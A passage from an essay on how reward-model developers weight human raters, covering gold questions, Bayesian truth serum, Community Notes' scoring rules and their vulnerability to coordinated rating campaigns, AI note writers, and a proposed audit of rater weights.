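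Choosing gold questions by confidence could find uncontested items without anyone having to define the groups, an advantage that Liu and colleagues don't discuss. In the 80/20 example, a well-calibrated reward model would give the majority's answer to a contested item a probability of 77%, so that item would not become a gold question. The method would fail for a group missing from the reward model's training data, because the model could then be very confident of an answer that the whole group rejects.

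Hidden gold questions can still make minority raters give the answers they think are expected on contested items. The developer could promise never to score anyone on items where careful people disagree, and let an auditor check that it keeps the promise.

Another approach rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted, even if most raters disagree with them. In Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004), raters give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. If raters expect 15% to say "unsafe" and 23% do, "unsafe" scores log(23/15), or 0.43, while "safe" scores log(77/85), or −0.10. Under Prelec's assumptions, answering honestly is the best strategy as long as others are honest too. However, raters must make a prediction for every item, and those who coordinate can still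 cheat the method.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, is a rare case of a large rating system with published rules about whose ratings count. Contributors write notes that add context to posts, and other contributors rate them. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe the model behind it:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

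If only people on one side like a note, the last term accounts for their ratings and the note's estimated helpfulness stays low. Under the basic rule, X publishes a note when its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. Approval from people who usually disagree therefore counts for more than the same amount of approval from one side.

Raters also get a score, which Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* defines as (s − 10h) / t. Here t is the number of ratings that count toward the score, s is the number of those that matched the note's final status (Helpful or Not Helpful), and h is the number of notes the rater called helpful although other raters strongly agreed they were abusive. A rater who matched on 14 of 20 notes scores 0.70 if h is 0 and 0.20 if h is 1.

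The main scoring model runs twice, and between runs it drops every rater who scores below 0.66. The remaining raters count equally, whether they score 0.67 or 0.99, although Community Notes describes this as giving more weight to good raters. The rule therefore resembles Brennan's exam more than Mill's extra votes.

Community Notes' published code confirms the cutoff rule, but in a copy stored in August 2025, 10 is only the minimum penalty, and the penalty rises the more abusive other raters found the note. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) explains that separate models for particular topics skip the cutoff because it would remove too many ratings. A contributor's ratings could therefore be excluded from the main model's final run but still count in some topic models.

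The score is better designed than most reliability scores in one respect, which is that raters lose little by disagreeing about divisive notes. Those notes usually stay at "Needs More Ratings" and don't affect anyone's score. This is close to scoring people only on uncontested items. But the model places everyone on a single scale of viewpoints, so a group that differs from the rest in some other way, such as religion, could still lose influence for sincere disagreement.

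The score also rewards prediction. *Community Notes by X*, an outside commentary, calls it strange that raters lose influence for failing to anticipate the group's decision. To stop raters from copying known results, Community Notes scores only ratings made within 48 hours of a note's creation and before its outcome is known, but raters can still guess the outcome. Later ratings still affect the note's status but not the rater's score.

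Organized campaigns can use that gap. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful after the note had reached Helpful status. The note lost that status after about a day, though this doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change. The Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and a second channel.

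Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters on 20,000 notes. Some "bad" raters marked down notes they knew were helpful. The cutoff removed most of these raters while they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of the pool, they shifted the consensus enough to pass as reliable, and no helpful notes got through. When bad raters targeted only notes with one viewpoint, they had to make up about 20% of the pool to block all of those notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. When raters were polarized or preferred notes from one side, as few as 5% bad raters could block most of the targeted notes. The simulated bad raters always knew which notes were helpful, so real campaigns would probably need more people.

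Publishing the rules makes such attacks easier to plan, which is the best argument against disclosure. But it also let Truong and colleagues find the weakness. They couldn't run the same test on Meta's or TikTok's versions, because neither company gives access to its data or algorithm.

Community Notes publishes its notes, ratings and contributor data daily along with the code, so it discloses far more than any AI developer. It does less well at allowing challenges. Outsiders can propose alternative scoring methods, but X develops the core algorithm internally. X lets people request another review of a note on their own post, but its help page lists no appeal for raters with low scores.

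These ratings now train AI models too. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the team behind the system, describes an AI writer that produced 52% of the notes rated Helpful in June 2026. One of the writer's language models had extra training on Community Notes data. Human ratings still determine which notes appear and how many an AI writer may submit. The daily quota depends on the share of its notes rated Helpful minus the share rated Not Helpful. A result of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. But Miller and colleagues run their writer through several accounts, so a limit on each account doesn't necessarily limit the organization behind them. A cap on raters would have the same loophole if one person could open two accounts.

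### A short audit

A team that trains a reward model could check its own weights in three steps:

1. **Report the distribution of influence.** For each kind of judgment, give the number of raters, the effective number and the share held by the top tenth. Compare the average weights of demographic groups and of raters with different views. Count filtered raters as having a weight of zero.
2. **Retrain with equal weights.** Use the same comparisons and settings, and put back any comparisons that the method filtered out. Train at least two equal-weight models with different random seeds, to see how many verdicts change by chance.
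3. **List the verdicts that change.** Run all the models on comparisons that none of them has seen, and note where the weighted model prefers a different output.

Equal weighting is only a baseline and may not be the fairest choice. Retraining costs money, but a reward model usually costs much less to train than the language model it helps train. Influence functions can help identify which raters to examine more closely.

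Suppose the team tests the models on 2,000 comparisons. The two equal-weight models disagree on 80 of them, and the weighted model disagrees with the first equal-weight model on 200. The weights have therefore changed many more verdicts than chance would. Sixty of those 200 disagreements concern facts the team can look up, and the weighted model is right on 45 of them. That supports giving accurate raters more weight on factual questions.

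The other 140 changes are on contested items, and 110 of them go against the raters whose weight fell. Better accuracy on facts can't justify these changes. The team would have to give those raters and the model's users a separate reason for the changes, or go back to equal weights on contested items.
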